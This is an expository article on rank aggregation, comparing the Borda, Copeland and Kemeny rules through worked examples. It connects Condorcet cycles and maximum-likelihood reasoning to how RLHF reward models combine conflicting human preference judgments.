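# Combining conflicting rankings from many raters: the Kemeny, Borda and Copeland rules, and what Arrow's theorem means for training AI on one objective

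## What is being combined when many raters rank the same options?

Rank aggregation is the task of turning several rankings of the same options into one. People need it whenever they disagree but must share an answer, as when voters choose among candidates or paid workers judge which of several chatbot responses is best. Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and, more recently, computer scientists study problems of this kind in a field called social choice theory.

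In 1770 the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each candidate points according to its place on each voter's list. His colleague the Marquis de Condorcet objected that head-to-head majorities should decide instead, and researchers are still divided between the two positions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet a short list of demands that each look reasonable (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, 2016). Interest has since spread to the training of language models, because developers collect comparisons from many people and fit a single score to all of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when those people really disagree, fitting the score aggregates their preferences, and that the training procedure hides how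 it settles the conflicts.

### Rankings, profiles and pairwise counts

A rater is a person who ranks or compares options. A ranking lists all the options from best to worst, without ties, so it is complete (it puts one of any two options above the other) and transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z). Three options can be ranked in six ways, and ten in more than 3.5 million.

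The full list of the raters' rankings, one for each rater, is a profile. An aggregation rule takes in a profile and returns a consensus ranking, in which ties may occur. Suppose that eleven raters have ranked three options, A, B and C:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The table omits who gave which ranking, but this doesn't matter if the rule treats all raters alike. It also omits how strongly raters prefer one option to another, because the rankings themselves don't include that information. A rater who finds A barely better than B and a rater who finds B intolerable may both write A>B>C.

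Much of the theory works with pairwise counts, which are the numbers of raters who put one option above another. If five raters rank the options A>B>C, two rank them C>A>B, and the other four put B above A, then A leads B by 7 to 4. The majority margin of x over y is the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
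|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| B against C | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C against A | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With an odd number of raters and no ties in their rankings, a margin is never zero, so every pair has a majority on one side. (Reversing a pair only flips the sign: the margin of B over A is −3.)

These pairwise counts contain less information than the profile. Two raters with exactly opposite rankings split 1–1 on every pair, whatever the rankings are, so you can't tell from the counts alone whether both put A in the middle or both put B there.

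### Condorcet's paradox

A majority graph shows the pairwise results, with an arrow from x to y whenever more raters prefer x to y than y to x. An option with arrows to all the others is called a Condorcet winner. It beats every other option in a pairwise comparison, which makes it an obvious choice for first place.

The eleven raters do not have one, because their arrows run from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. This loop is a Condorcet cycle, and the fact that majorities can produce one is Condorcet's paradox. Whichever option is ranked first, a majority prefers another: six raters prefer C to A, seven prefer A to B, and nine prefer B to C.

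Each of the eleven raters has a transitive ranking, but counting votes pair by pair does not preserve that transitivity. The cycle appears only because the three majorities consist of different people. The five A>B>C raters are in the majority for A over B and for B over C, but in the minority on C against A. Each of the other two camps is also in two majorities and one minority. No rater is in all three majorities, since that would require preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

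It takes very little to remove the cycle from this profile. If one of the two C>A>B raters switched to A>C>B, A would beat C by 6 to 5 and become the Condorcet winner. (In large elections cycles are in fact rare.)

When the majorities don't settle the matter, one natural approach is to look for a ranking close to everyone's. The usual measure of closeness is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. For example, A>B>C and B>C>A disagree about A and B and about A and C, but both put B above C, so the distance between them is 2 out of a possible 3. The distance is also the number of swaps of neighboring options needed to turn one ranking into the other. In this example, A moves down past B and then past C.

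By the same count, each camp in the example lies at distance 2 from each of the others, so any preference among the camps has to come from their sizes. The three best-known rules all give different results on this profile. Borda's rule puts B first, Copeland's (which counts head-to-head wins) leaves all three options tied, and Kemeny's (which minimizes the total Kendall tau distance to the raters) puts A first.

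### How a language model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. After its first round of training, a model reproduces the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. RLHF uses people's judgments because they can often recognize the better of two responses, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

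*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of its early systems. The company hired about forty contractors, whose work included writing example answers. OpenAI first tuned the language model directly on these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

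The next step was to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusted it until the responses people preferred tended to get the higher numbers. Finally, the language model went through reinforcement learning. It generated responses, received the reward model's score for each, and shifted toward responses that scored well. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point.

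Splitting rankings into pairs is also how the pairwise table above was produced. If A, B and C were three responses to one prompt, the eleven raters would supply 33 comparisons, including seven for A over B and four for B over A. InstructGPT's developers kept the pairs from one ranking together in a single training step because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them. But the loss they minimized was still an average over separate pairs.

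To connect rewards with comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the reward of response x, the model sets the probability that a rater prefers x to y at

P(x over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal and about 73 percent when the first option's reward is higher by 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the most common form of reward model.

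Practice has become more varied since 2022. Many developers ask raters to mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight steps, though Lambert notes that reward-model training often keeps only which response the rater preferred. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, tune the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. AI systems now also supply part of the feedback, but the leading developers do not publish how much. Preference training is now one of several stages. DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences only in the last stage of training its reasoning model R1, alongside problems with checkable answers.

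RLHF also differs from an election, and from the eleven-rater example, because there is no short list of options that everyone ranks. A language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the data cover only a sparse sample of them, judged by a small group of people. The reward model has to extend those judgments to responses and prompts that no rater saw, and to users who were never asked for their preferences.

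### Error or conflict

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, finds two explanations in the history of the subject for why raters disagree. The eighteenth-century founders held the "rationalist" view that there is a correct ranking and people sometimes misjudge it. The "relativist" view, dominant in modern social choice theory, is that people want different things and a rule should find a fair compromise between them.

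If voters disagree because some of them are mistaken, each vote is evidence about which option is better. Suppose that one of two options really is better, and that each of a hundred voters identifies it with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. If the vote is 55 to 45, that result is about 58 times more probable if the 55 are right than if the 45 are, so the majority's choice is the better bet. This calculation assumes that voters err independently, which they don't if they share a source of misinformation. If each voter is wrong more often than right, the same calculation favors the minority's choice.

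The two views come apart most clearly on a cycle. Condorcet's own example had sixty voters, and Young supplies it with a subject, crime policy. Hiring more police beats longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training programs for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and the training programs beat more police by 35 to 25. If the voters are trying to judge which policy cuts crime most per dollar, then a true ranking exists. A true ranking contains no cycle, so at least one of the three majorities must be mistaken, and the task is to work out which. But suppose the voters differ over how far the state should punish and how far it should rehabilitate. Then all three majorities report real preferences, and there is no mistake to find. (The choice of view does not always change the choice of rule. Young shows that under suitable conditions both lead to the same one.)

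Standard reward modeling treats disagreement between raters as error. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single underlying strength and treats comparisons as noisy measurements of these strengths. The rate of agreement between raters cannot show whether this assumption is right. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which could equally result from careless raters applying the same standard or careful raters with different tastes.

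For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been released only in aggregated form. Four raters had judged each pair of responses in the first dataset, and three to five had in the second. Setting aside cases where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found raters on opposite sides in 39 percent of the pairs in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most frequent cause, at 38 percent in the first dataset and 44 percent in the second. Outright faults in a response, such as made-up facts, were a cause in 14 and 24 percent.

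That is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. It is weaker evidence about what the raters had in mind, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with each other on the labels. In about a fifth of the cases, the prompt had two possible interpretations and each response answered a different one. These cases fall outside the error column, but they aren't necessarily conflicts of values, since the raters might agree once someone clarified the prompt.

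Some answers may also express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. So one may have to decide which answers belong in the profile before choosing a rule to combine them, and that decision can change the result too.

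How a developer should handle a split depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles. Raters may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' standards to more cases than the designers have time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. In the 7–4 split between A and B, if the raters are stand-ins, the four who preferred B have probably misread the brief, and recording "A" is reasonable. If the raters are evidence of what a community thinks, the finding is the 64 to 36 percent split, and recording only "A" would lose most of it. If they have authority, how much the four should count is a question of fairness. Coyne thinks majority rule is a sensible starting point for answering it but needs a moral argument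 behind it.

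## How do Borda, Copeland and Kemeny build a consensus ranking?

The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all agree with a majority vote when there are two options, but they can produce different rankings when there are three or more, because each extends majority voting differently. Borda's and Copeland's rules score each option and sort the options by score, while Kemeny's rule scores whole rankings.

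### Borda: points for each place

Borda presented his method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and it appeared in print in 1784. He was criticizing plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite. Young illustrates the problem with 21 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Seven voters rank them X>Z>Y, seven Y>Z>X, six Z>Y>X and one X>Y>Z. X has the most first places, with 8 against 7 for Y and 6 for Z. Yet 13 of the 21 voters prefer Z to X, and 13 prefer Z to Y.

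Borda's remedy was to give points for every place. With m options, each rater gives m − 1 points to the top option, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. An option's Borda score is its total over all raters, and the consensus ranking lists the options from the highest score to the lowest. In Young's example Z scores 26, Y 21 and X 16, which is exactly the reverse of the plurality order. (Any scale with equal steps between places gives the same result.)

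Among the eleven raters, B gets 2 points from each of the four who put it first and 1 from each of the five who put it second, for a total of 13. A gets 12 and C gets 8, so Borda's consensus ranking is B>A>C.

The scores look as if they depend on exact positions, but the pairwise counts are enough to compute them. The points a rater gives an option equal the number of options below it on that rater's list, and each of those is one pairwise comparison in the option's favor. If n(x,y) is the number of raters who prefer x to y, then

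Borda(x) = the sum of n(x,y) over all the other options y

In a table of pairwise counts, the Borda score is therefore the sum of a row:

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **B** | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| **C** | 6 | 2 | – | 8 |

The table also shows why B can finish ahead of A even though seven of the eleven raters prefer A to B. B gets 3 fewer votes than A in their direct comparison but 4 more against C (9 to A's 5), so its total is 1 higher. Adding up each option's majority margins gives the same order (4 for B, 2 for A and −6 for C), because this only shifts and rescales the scores.

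When options have equal scores, *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, by Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, treats the tie as a set of consensus rankings, one for each way of ordering the tied options. The paper also distinguishes three ways to turn scores into a ranking, and all three give different results for the eleven raters. The first sorts the options by total score, which gives B>A>C. The second puts the top scorer first, deletes it and rescores the remaining options. B comes first and C then beats A by 6 to 5, so the ranking is B>C>A. The third puts the lowest scorer last, deletes it and rescores the rest. C comes last and A then beats B by 7 to 4, so the ranking is A>B>C. In the paper's simulations with 100 rankings of ten options, the three methods usually produced quite similar rankings when they used Borda points, so the eleven raters are an unusual case. "Borda's rule" normally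 means sorting by total score, and it does here.

### Copeland: wins minus losses

Copeland's rule ranks options by their record in pairwise comparisons:

Copeland(x) = (number of options that x beats) − (number of options that beat x)

The size of a win doesn't affect an option's Copeland score. In the eleven raters' cycle, each option has one win and one loss, so all three score 0 and tie. With three options, every cycle produces this tie, however lopsided the majorities.

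With an even number of raters, two options can also draw, and the ranking can then depend on how the rule scores each result. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and X draws with Z. Wins minus losses gives X, Y and Z scores of 1, 0 and −1, so the ranking is X>Y>Z. Brandt and colleagues note that some versions of the rule count only wins, which here would tie X and Y at one each. Adding half a point for a draw also gives X>Y>Z.

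The mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed the rule in 1951, but the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull described a very similar one in a short Latin tract, probably written between 1274 and 1283. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) published the tract for the first time in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. The tract explains how the members of a religious chapter should elect a prelate from among themselves. Two candidates leave the hall, the others declare under oath which of the two is worthier, and the winner gets a dot beside his letter. After every pair has been compared, the candidate with the most dots wins. If a pair draws, both candidates get a full dot, which in the example of X, Y and Z would give 2, 1 and 1. If the totals are level, the chapter votes again, and if that fails it draws lots.

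Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, and Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that the election would have taken ten to twenty hours. Perhaps for that reason, Llull described a shorter procedure in 1299, in which the loser of each comparison drops out and the winner meets the next candidate. Sixteen candidates then need only 15 comparisons, but the result can depend on their order. On the eleven-rater profile, the option that enters last always wins. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. Llull would not have worried much about this, since he saw an election as a way to discover whom God considered worthiest.

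Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, almost certainly handwrote the only surviving copy of Llull's 1299 text. In a treatise of 1433–34, he proposed electing the king by what is now called Borda's rule, more than three centuries before Borda. The treatise's modern editors thought he had taken the system from Llull. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2004) conclude in *Die Wahlsysteme des Nicolaus Cusanus* that he had not. Their conclusion fits Llull's 1299 procedure, which eliminates candidates and does not add up points.

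### Kemeny: the closest ranking

In 1959 the American mathematician John Kemeny proposed treating the raters' rankings as data and looking for the ranking that best represents them. His measure of fit was the Kendall tau distance. The cost of a candidate ranking R is its total distance to the raters:

K(R) = the sum of d(R, Rᵢ) over all raters i

Here Rᵢ is rater i's ranking and d is the Kendall tau distance. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings.

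For the eleven raters, A>B>C is at distance 0 from the five raters who gave that ranking and at distance 2 from the other six, so its cost is 12. The other five rankings cost more:

| Ranking | Majorities it contradicts, with their margins | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | C over A (1) | 12 |
| B>C>A | A over B (3) | 14 |
| B>A>C | A over B (3), C over A (1) | 15 |
| C>A>B | B over C (7) | 18 |
| A>C>B | B over C (7), C over A (1) | 19 |
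| C>B>A | B over C (7), A over B (3) | 21 |

Kemeny's consensus is therefore A>B>C. Borda's ranking, B>A>C, comes third in the table.

In every row, the total number of disagreements is 11 plus the margins in the middle column. Whatever a ranking says about A and B, at least four raters disagree with it. At least two disagree about B and C, and at least five about C and A. A ranking that followed every majority would therefore have only 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 disagreements. Each time a ranking goes against a majority, it adds that majority's margin to the total. For example, putting B above A contradicts seven raters instead of four, which adds 3.

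Kemeny's problem can therefore be restated in terms of the majority graph, as Peters (2026) sets out in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Each arrow is labelled with its margin, and the task is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycles. The two problems have the same solutions because any graph without cycles gives a ranking, and any ranking corresponds to reversing the arrows it contradicts. Computer scientists call the graph version the weighted feedback arc set problem. With three options in a cycle, reversing the narrowest majority is enough, which for the eleven raters is C over A. With many options, cycles can overlap, and the best set becomes hard to compute.

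### Directions and margins

Copeland's rule uses only the direction of each arrow in the majority graph, while Borda and Kemeny also use the margins. Suppose that one of the five A>B>C raters moves C from last place to first, giving C>A>B. The three majorities keep their directions, but their margins change from 3, 7 and 1 to 3, 5 and 3. Copeland's rule still returns a three-way tie. The Borda scores become 12 for B, 11 for A and 10 for C, so C now trails B by only two points.

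Kemeny's rule now has two answers. Reversing A over B adds 3 disagreements with the raters, and so does reversing C over A, so B>C>A and A>B>C both have a total of 14. Unlike a tie between Borda scores, this tie can't be written as a single ranking with ties, because both rankings put B above C but one puts A at the top and the other at the bottom. Formal definitions therefore let Kemeny's rule return a set of rankings. A user who needs just one has to choose among them, for instance at random.

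Borda's rule counts every margin, so a large win over a weak option can make up for a loss to a strong one. Kemeny's rule uses the sizes of the margins only when the majorities form a cycle. Otherwise, its ranking follows every majority, however narrow.

### The most likely ranking when raters make mistakes

In 1785, Condorcet asked which true ranking would best explain the raters' rankings if they disagree because some of them are wrong. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, finds that Condorcet answered this correctly for three options but became confused with four or more. Young worked out the general answer, which is Kemeny's rule.

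Suppose that there is a true ranking, that each rater judges every pair of options, and that each judgment is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2. Suppose also that all the judgments are independent. With n raters and m options, there are M = n × m(m − 1)/2 judgments in total. If R were the true ranking, every judgment that agrees with R would be correct and every judgment that contradicts it would be a mistake. The number of mistakes would then be K(R), Kemeny's cost. So the probability of seeing these judgments if R is true is

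P(judgments given R) = p^(M − K(R)) × (1 − p)^K(R) = p^M × φ^K(R), where φ = (1 − p)/p

Because p is greater than 1/2, φ is less than 1, and the probability is highest when K(R) is lowest. Kemeny's ranking is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the ranking that, if true, would make the data most probable. This holds for any p above 1/2, so we don't need to know its exact value.

The eleven raters supply 33 judgments. If each judgment is right with probability 0.6, φ is 2/3, and each additional judgment that disagrees with a ranking divides the probability of the data under that ranking by 1.5. The data are 2.25 times as probable if the true ranking is A>B>C as if it is B>C>A, and about 38 times as probable as if it is C>B>A.

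The same reasoning resolves the cycle in Condorcet's example of sixty voters, which Young recast as a choice between crime policies. The narrowest majority, 33 to 27, preferred more police to longer sentences. Reversing that preference puts longer sentences first, training programs second and more police last. This ranking agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise judgments, while the next best agrees with 100.

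The argument has a gap, because independent judgments can form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. With three options and p = 0.6, a rater's three judgments would form a cycle 24 percent of the time. The usual fix is the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes a rater who compares every pair as before but starts again whenever the answers contain a cycle. The probability that a rater reports the ranking S when the truth is R is then proportional to φ^d(R,S), so each additional pair out of order multiplies it by φ. If the truth is A>B>C and p is 0.6, a rater reports that ranking 28 percent of the time. Each of the two rankings at distance 1 has a probability of 19 percent, each of the two at distance 2 has 13 percent, and the complete reverse has 8 percent. Discarding the cycles rescales the probabilities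 by the same constant for every true ranking, so Kemeny's ranking is still the most likely one.

The assumption that all raters are equally reliable is easy to relax. If rater i is right with a known probability pᵢ, the maximum-likelihood method weights that rater's judgments by log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), so a rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 percent of the time. Other assumptions are harder to relax. Real raters presumably find some pairs much easier than others, and one misunderstanding can affect many of their judgments at once. Under a different model of the errors, a different rule is generally the maximum-likelihood one, so Young's result supports Kemeny's rule only to the extent that errors behave as his model assumes.

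### The most likely best option

Often only first place matters, as when a developer wants the best response to a prompt. The option most likely to be best does not always come first in the most likely ranking, because its chance of being best is the combined probability of all the rankings that put it first. Young pointed out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option than the most likely ranking does.

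Suppose that all six rankings seemed equally likely before the eleven raters voted. The probability that A is best is then proportional to φ^12 + φ^19, where the exponents count the pairwise disagreements between the raters and each of the two rankings that begin with A. For B, it is proportional to φ^14 + φ^15. If p is 0.6, A is best with probability 55 percent and B with probability 39 percent. But if p is 0.52, B is ahead by 38 percent to 36. When p is below about 0.544, B is the better guess for first place, even though A>B>C is still the most likely complete ranking.

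This happens because φ is close to 1 when raters do only slightly better than chance, and φ^K then falls almost in a straight line as K rises. The option most likely to be best is therefore the one with the lowest total K across the rankings that begin with it. The totals are 31 for A (12 + 19), 29 for B and 39 for C. Across all the rankings that begin with x, disagreements about the other options add up to the same amount whichever option x is, so the totals differ only because of the votes against x in its own comparisons. The option with the fewest votes against it has the highest Borda score. So if the judgments are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best, for any number of options.

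### How many noisy rankings are enough

A developer who pays for each ranking may care more about how many raters to hire than about getting the best estimate from a fixed set of raters. Caragiannis and colleagues worked out, for the Mallows model, how many complete rankings a rule needs to recover the whole true ranking with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable risk of failure.

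Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs no more rankings than any other rule. Being the maximum-likelihood rule doesn't guarantee this, since the paper gives another noise model in which the maximum-likelihood rule needs more rankings than necessary. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both succeed with a number of rankings proportional to ln(m/ε), and no rule can succeed with a number that grows more slowly.

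The same proof works for both rules. In the Mallows model, the majority on each pair of options tends to be correct, with an expected margin of at least 2p − 1 per rater. The chance that a given majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of raters, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of options. When every majority is correct, the majority graph has no cycle and both rules return the true ranking. With p = 0.6 and a 5 percent risk of failure, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows that about 340 rankings are enough for ten options and about 575 for a hundred.

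For Borda's rule, the paper proves that a number of rankings proportional to m² × ln(m/ε) is enough. This is an upper limit, so Borda's rule may not need more rankings than the others. Plurality voting needs far more, and the number grows exponentially with the number of options, because hardly anyone puts the weakest ones first. With ten options and p = 0.6, the worst option tops fewer than 1 percent of lists, so a plurality count gives almost no information about how it compares with the second worst.

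These results suggest that the choice among Borda, Copeland and Kemeny matters less for large groups, because all three converge on the true ranking if the disagreement is noise of this kind. By the same reasoning, a cycle among three options that persists across thousands of raters is evidence against the noise model, unless p is very close to 1/2. The guarantees assume that every rater ranks every option, but language-model developers collect rankings of only a handful of responses at a time, so their data are much sparser.

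### When raters want different things

The statistical case for Kemeny's rule assumes a true ranking that raters can be right or wrong about, so it fails if they disagree because their preferences conflict. Without a true ranking, p has no meaning and more raters have nothing to converge on. The maximum-likelihood ranking can still be computed, but it doesn't estimate anything.

The pattern of the rankings sometimes indicates which case applies. The Mallows model predicts a single cluster, with rankings getting rarer the further they are from the truth. The eleven raters' rankings look more like three camps than one truth with errors around it. If A>B>C were true and p were 0.6, the rankings one swap away (B>A>C and A>C>B) should be more common than those two swaps away. Yet no rater gave either of them, which would happen by chance only about once in 190 tries.

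Kemeny's own justification for his rule still applies in such cases. The ranking with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings is a kind of median, and so a natural compromise. But Kemeny left open whether to minimize the sum of the distances or the sum of their squares, which would give a kind of mean. Young argues for the median with an example of 41 voters. Twenty-one rank the options X>Y>Z, five Y>Z>X, four Z>X>Y and eleven Z>Y>X. The median is X>Y>Z, the exact ranking of more than half the voters, while the mean is Y>X>Z. Young objects that the mean gives the eleven Z>Y>X voters extra influence over the order of X and Y only because they hold an unusual opinion about Z. This is convincing if each pairwise judgment should count equally. It is less convincing if a compromise should avoid leaving anyone very far from what they wanted, which is the effect of squaring the distances.

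The choice is similar for the eleven raters. Kemeny's A>B>C matches the largest group's ranking exactly but overrules each of the other six raters on two of the three pairs. Borda's B>A>C overrules nine raters on just one pair each but completely reverses the ranking of the two C>A>B raters.

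## Which rules respect majority preferences?

The eleven raters' majorities form a cycle, so every ranking has to overrule at least one of them. In a profile without a cycle, one ranking follows every majority, but not every rule returns it. Social choice theorists test rules against several requirements:

- If more than half of the raters put the same option first, the consensus ranking puts it first.
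- If there is a Condorcet winner, the consensus ranking puts it first. This is Condorcet consistency.
- The consensus ranking never puts first an option that loses every pairwise comparison, known as a Condorcet loser.
- If the majorities contain no cycle, the consensus ranking reproduces their order.
- If every option in some group beats every option outside it, the whole group ranks above the rest.

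The requirement about groups, called the extended Condorcet criterion, implies all the others. A Condorcet winner is a group of one, so it must come first. If there is a Condorcet loser, the other options form a group that beats it, so it must come last. If the majorities have no cycle, the top option, the top two, the top three and so on each form such a group, which fixes the whole order. An option that more than half of the raters put first is a Condorcet winner, so it must also come first.

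### A proof for Copeland and Kemeny

We therefore only need to show that Copeland's and Kemeny's rules rank every member of such a group above every option outside it. For Copeland's rule, suppose there are m options and each of k options beats all m − k others. An option in the group has at least m − k wins and at most k − 1 losses, so its Copeland score is at least m − 2k + 1. An option outside has at least k losses and at most m − k − 1 wins, so its score is at most m − 2k − 1. Every member of the group therefore scores at least two points more than every option outside it.

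Kemeny's rule ranks every member above every outsider. If a ranking puts some outsider above some member, then somewhere in it an outsider y stands directly above a member x. Swapping the two leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Because x beats y, the swap also lowers the ranking's total distance to the raters by x's majority margin over y, so the original ranking was not the closest one. By the same argument, a Kemeny ranking never puts an option directly above one that beats it. For the eleven raters, Kemeny's rule gives A>B>C, which overrules the majority for C over A, but those options are first and last in the ranking.

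The proof depends on measuring the distance between rankings by counting the pairs of options they order differently. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) examines a variant of the Kemeny rule that also counts disagreements about sets of three options, and finds that this variant does not always rank a Condorcet winner first.

### Where Borda's rule departs from the majority

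Borda's rule fails four of the five requirements, as an example from Brandt and colleagues shows with five raters. Three rank the options X>Y>Z and two rank them Y>Z>X. A majority puts X first, and X beats both Y and Z by 3 to 2, while Y beats Z by 5 to 0. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both return X>Y>Z, but Borda's rule puts Y first, with 7 points to X's 6 and Z's 2.

An option can lose under the Borda rule even when far more than three in five raters put it first. Suppose most raters put X first and Y second, and everyone else puts Y first and X last. Each rater in the majority gives X one point more than Y, while each of the others gives Y m − 1 points more than X. With ten options and 100 raters, Y wins by 811 points to 801 even if 89 raters put X first.

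Not everyone considers this a defect. Brandt and colleagues note that some people describe Borda's rule as a compromise that takes minority views into account even against a united majority. In this example, all 100 raters rank Y first or second, while 11 rank X last.

Borda's rule does guarantee something weaker. With n raters, the number who prefer x to y is half of n plus half of x's majority margin over y. Adding this up over the other m − 1 options gives

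Borda(x) = n(m − 1)/2 + half the sum of x's majority margins

The term n(m − 1)/2 is the average Borda score, because the margins add up to zero (each pair of options contributes the same number once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign). A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it scores above the average. A Condorcet loser scores below the average, so it can't come first, but it doesn't always come last. If the five raters reversed their rankings, X would lose to both Y and Z head to head but still finish ahead of Y by 4 points to 3.

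Scoring rules give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Borda's is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser, as *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) recounts. Plurality voting can elect one, as in the 21-voter example that illustrated Borda's original complaint.

Borda scores alone can't identify a Condorcet winner. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) shows that any option with an above-average score could be the Condorcet winner under some set of rankings that produces the same scores. For example, suppose three raters rank the options Y>X>Z, one X>Y>Z and one Z>X>Y. The scores are again 7 for Y, 6 for X and 2 for Z, but this time Y is the Condorcet winner.

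Recalculating the scores after each deletion solves the problem. A Condorcet winner's Borda score stays above the average whichever other options are removed, so it is never the lowest. Repeatedly deleting the lowest scorer therefore always leaves a Condorcet winner in first place. With the original five raters, Z is deleted first, and X then beats Y by 3 to 2.

### How often Borda misses a Condorcet winner

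Theoretical estimates depend on which profiles one considers likely. A common assumption is that there are three options and very many raters, and that every way of dividing the raters among the six rankings is equally likely. A Condorcet winner then exists in 15 cases out of 16. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates that in 89.2 percent of those cases, Borda's rule and the scoring rule that finds Condorcet winners most often both choose the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule therefore fails to choose it in at most 10.8 percent of those cases. Under the same assumption, plurality voting elects a Condorcet loser about once in 36 elections.

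Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, used real rankings from sources such as Formula 1 races, Spotify charts and quality-of-life indicators for cities. From each dataset they generated 500 elections with 15 options and 30 voters. Overall, 86 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Borda's rule chose the Condorcet winner in 88 percent of those, but in only 77 percent on the Formula 1 data. Plurality voting also chose the Condorcet winner 88 percent of the time overall, which surprised the researchers because plurality ignores everything below first place. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly deletes the option with the fewest first places, chose the Condorcet winner 94 percent of the time.

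Most of the "voters" in these elections are laps, weeks or statistical indicators, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often Borda's rule would miss a Condorcet winner with human raters. But they show that the problem occurs in real data. It is rarer when voters largely agree. In the datasets with the most similar rankings, every rule found the Condorcet winner at least 95 percent of the time.

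### Ties under Copeland's rule

With an odd number of raters and m options, each option's Copeland score must be one of the m values m − 1, m − 3, …, −(m − 1). If no two options have the same score, each value occurs exactly once. The option with m − 1 then beats all the others, the option with m − 3 beats all but that one, and so on, so there is no cycle. Any cycle in the majority graph therefore produces a tie in Copeland's ranking.

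In Boehmer and Schaar's elections without a Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule left a tie for first place 37 percent of the time and Borda's rule only 3 percent. (With 30 voters, some pairs also draw, which adds to the ties.)

These ties occur because Copeland's rule ignores margins. The advantage of ignoring them is that most changes to individual rankings have no effect. If a rater moves an option down the list, its Copeland score stays the same unless the move changes the result of a pairwise comparison, whereas its Borda score falls by a point for every place. Copeland's rule also suits data in which different numbers of people judged different pairs, because it uses only the winner of each pair.

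### Combining two groups of raters

Suppose a developer collects rankings from two groups of raters, and both groups produce the same consensus ranking. The pooled rankings should then produce it too. This requirement is called reinforcement. More exactly, if the two groups have any consensus rankings in common, the pooled rankings must produce exactly those. Borda's rule meets this requirement because points add up across groups. Kemeny's rule meets it because distances also add up, so a ranking with the lowest total distance in each group has the lowest total distance overall.

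Kemeny's rule does not meet the corresponding requirement for winners. It puts A first for the eleven raters. In a second group of sixteen raters, six rank the options A>C>B, five C>B>A and five B>A>C. Their majorities also form a cycle, and Kemeny's rule returns A>C>B. A therefore comes first in both groups under Kemeny's rule, but among all 27 raters B beats both A and C by 14 to 13, so the rule must put B first.

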